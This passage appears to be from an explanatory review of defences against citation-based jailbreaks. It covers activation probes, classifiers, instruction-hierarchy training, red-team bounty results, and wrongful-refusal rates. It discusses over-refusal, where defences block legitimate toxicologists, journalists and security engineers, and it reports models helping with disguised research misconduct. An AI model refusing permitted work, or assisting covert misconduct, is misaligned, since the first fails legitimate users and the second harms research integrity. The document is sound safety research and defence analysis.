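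People paid to attack this system had to find one method that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 attempts on the new classifier, about half the rate per attempt.

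### Reading the model's internal values

The new classifier was also 50% more expensive to run than the old system, so Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe. This is a weighted sum of the activations that the protected model has already calculated, so it costs almost nothing. The probe watches every conversation and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The final score for those is

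0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination worked better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word would not be enough to flag a whole exchange. This could matter for citations, because the title of a legitimate paper may contain such a word.

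Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the finished system and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. None of their methods got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The improvement over the old system is likely but not certain. At the old rate, attackers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time.

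The probe tests for harmful content, not for deference to a source. Removing the source direction from a model's activations would be a more targeted defence, but so far it has worked only on trivia questions.

### Ranking instructions

Other safeguards train the model itself. OpenAI trains its models to follow its chain of command, which ranks the system message highest and text from tools such as web search lowest. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a set of acceptable answers that shrinks with each instruction:

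Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answer satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Here Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of answers that higher-ranking instructions allow, and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the next instruction down.

Suppose the system message forbids giving boiling times for eggs, and a user asks for a summary of an article on cooking eggs. The model should write a summary that leaves out the times, because that satisfies both the system message and the user. If the user insists on the times, the model can't satisfy both and should follow the system message. The article's prestige makes no difference in either case.

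Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to follow simple rules that a program can check, such as including a certain word in every reply, while an attacker model wrote messages designed to make it break them. They left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because a program can't reliably grade them. The training still reduced the model's rate of unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a written safety policy that the model had to interpret for each request.

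The training also made the model harder for people to attack. Paid testers got the model to break its rules in 36.2% of tasks before the training, 11.7% after it, and 7.1% when a second model also checked the trained model's answers.

This approach is limited when the cited source comes from a search instead of the user. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) found that models sometimes reverse the ranking and give tool text too much weight. It suggests this may be because tool results are usually correct in training. Search results are often more reliable than the user about facts, but a model that trusts a document's facts may also follow its instructions.

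In a citation attack, the request comes openly from the user, so the attack works without confusing the model about who is asking. Ranking instructions by source therefore helps only if a higher-ranking rule covers the request and the model recognises that it does.

### Safeguards on current models

Developers now use several of these methods together. OpenAI trains its models to refuse, runs classifiers, including some that read activations, and later checks for misuse. Its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods for the improvement and says the improvement also persists over longer tasks.

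Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models did. This could matter for requests that look respectable, because a model that asks why someone wants a summary is at least considering something other than the source.

It is hard to say how much these defences protect against citations. Guo and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues don't report requests that cite a source separately in their main results, and OpenAI's 91.5% figure covers a whole set of jailbreaks. An attack that made up 5% of such a set could succeed every time and lower the refusal rate by only five points. The paid testers were free to use citations against Anthropic's classifiers, which is mildly reassuring for weapons questions but means little for subjects such as fraud that those classifiers don't cover.

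### Wrongful refusals

Many people have good reasons to ask about a paper on a dangerous subject. A toxicologist may want a summary of a poisoning case, a journalist may need help with a report on extremist recruitment, and a security engineer may have to understand a published flaw before fixing it. Although these people are honest about their purpose, their requests can look much like a citation attack.

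The defences would fail these users in different cases. Verifying sources from memory would go wrong most often with obscure papers and anything published after the model's training, while checking for harm would go wrong with papers on dangerous subjects, however famous they are.

Yang and colleagues did not measure how often either system prompt made models refuse harmless requests with citations. A model that refused every request with a citation would have a defence pass rate of 100%, so it's unclear from the 74% pass rate whether the harm check is a good defence or just a restrictive one.

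Harmless requests probably far outnumber attacks, so even a low rate of wrongful refusals could block many legitimate requests. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests with citations are attacks. A defence that stops 74% of attacks would block about seven of them. It would also block about 500 harmless requests if it wrongly refused 5% of them, or about five if it wrongly refused 0.05%.

The last of these rates is close to what Anthropic reports. Cunningham and colleagues ran their finished system on real traffic for a month, without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers, but that older figure represents only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and in their own comparison the previous system's rate was only 0.073%. The new system needs much less compute than the old one, but the reduction in refusals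 may be fairly small.

An average flag rate over all traffic is also a poor measure of how often the system flags the people most likely to cite dangerous research. If one query in a thousand came from a scientist working on a sensitive subject, and all the flags fell on those queries, the system would flag half of them. The real share is surely lower, since some flagged queries must be real attacks. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

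Security staff already face this problem. Anthropic says in a 2026 system card that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses, because the model's greater hacking ability calls for a wider safety margin. They block such uses less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Anthropic found that Fable 5 very rarely wrongly refused prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing or bias, so wrongful refusals seem to affect mainly a few professions.

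Training can produce the same trade-off. Guo and colleagues included training tasks in which a harmless request looked forbidden and refusing counted as a failure. When they left these tasks out, the model's safety score rose from 95.7% to 97.4%, but its helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. For most uses, that gain in safety is too small to justify the loss of helpfulness.

### Covert misconduct and honest research

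*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) comes closest to testing for both errors on academic requests. It has 270 scenarios, each with four versions of a request for help with research misconduct and one harmless version. In one scenario, a researcher's experiment stopped early. The dishonest versions ask the model to fill in the missing results, some more openly than others, while the harmless version asks for help reporting what the researcher measured.

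Across 16 models, the refusal rate fell as the wording became less open:

| Version of the request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.4% |
| Overt | 55.5% |
| Covert | 45.4% |
| Most covert | 28.3% |

The first drop partly reflects a change of task, because many of the most overt prompts ask whether something is acceptable, while the others more often ask the model to do it. The fall from 55.5% to 28.3% is better evidence about the effect of disguise, because both versions ask for practical help and the same AI model wrote them.

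Meguimtsop and colleagues don't give an overall rate of wrongful refusals in their text, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Two judge models agreed on 99.0% of the answers to harmless requests, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. If both judges counted about the same number of refusals, each must have classed roughly 3% of the answers as refusals. So on this benchmark, models helped with most covert misconduct and seldom turned away honest researchers. There may be room to make them stricter, as long as they can still tell the two kinds of request apart.

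No model had both the highest refusal rate on the most covert requests and the highest helpfulness on harmless ones. This is weak evidence for the trade-off that Meguimtsop and colleagues describe, because if the two qualities were unrelated, the same model would come first in both only one time in 16. A correlation across all the models, or a test of one model at several levels of strictness, would be more informative.

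SciIntBench's matched design would suit the test that DarkCite's defences still need, although SciIntBench itself doesn't compare requests with and without citations. Each scenario would pair a harmful request with a legitimate one that cites the same paper, and a defence would have to refuse the first and answer the second. The papers would have to be real and on sensitive subjects, because a defence that correctly answers a request citing a paper about eggs might still refuse a legitimate one from a toxicologist.
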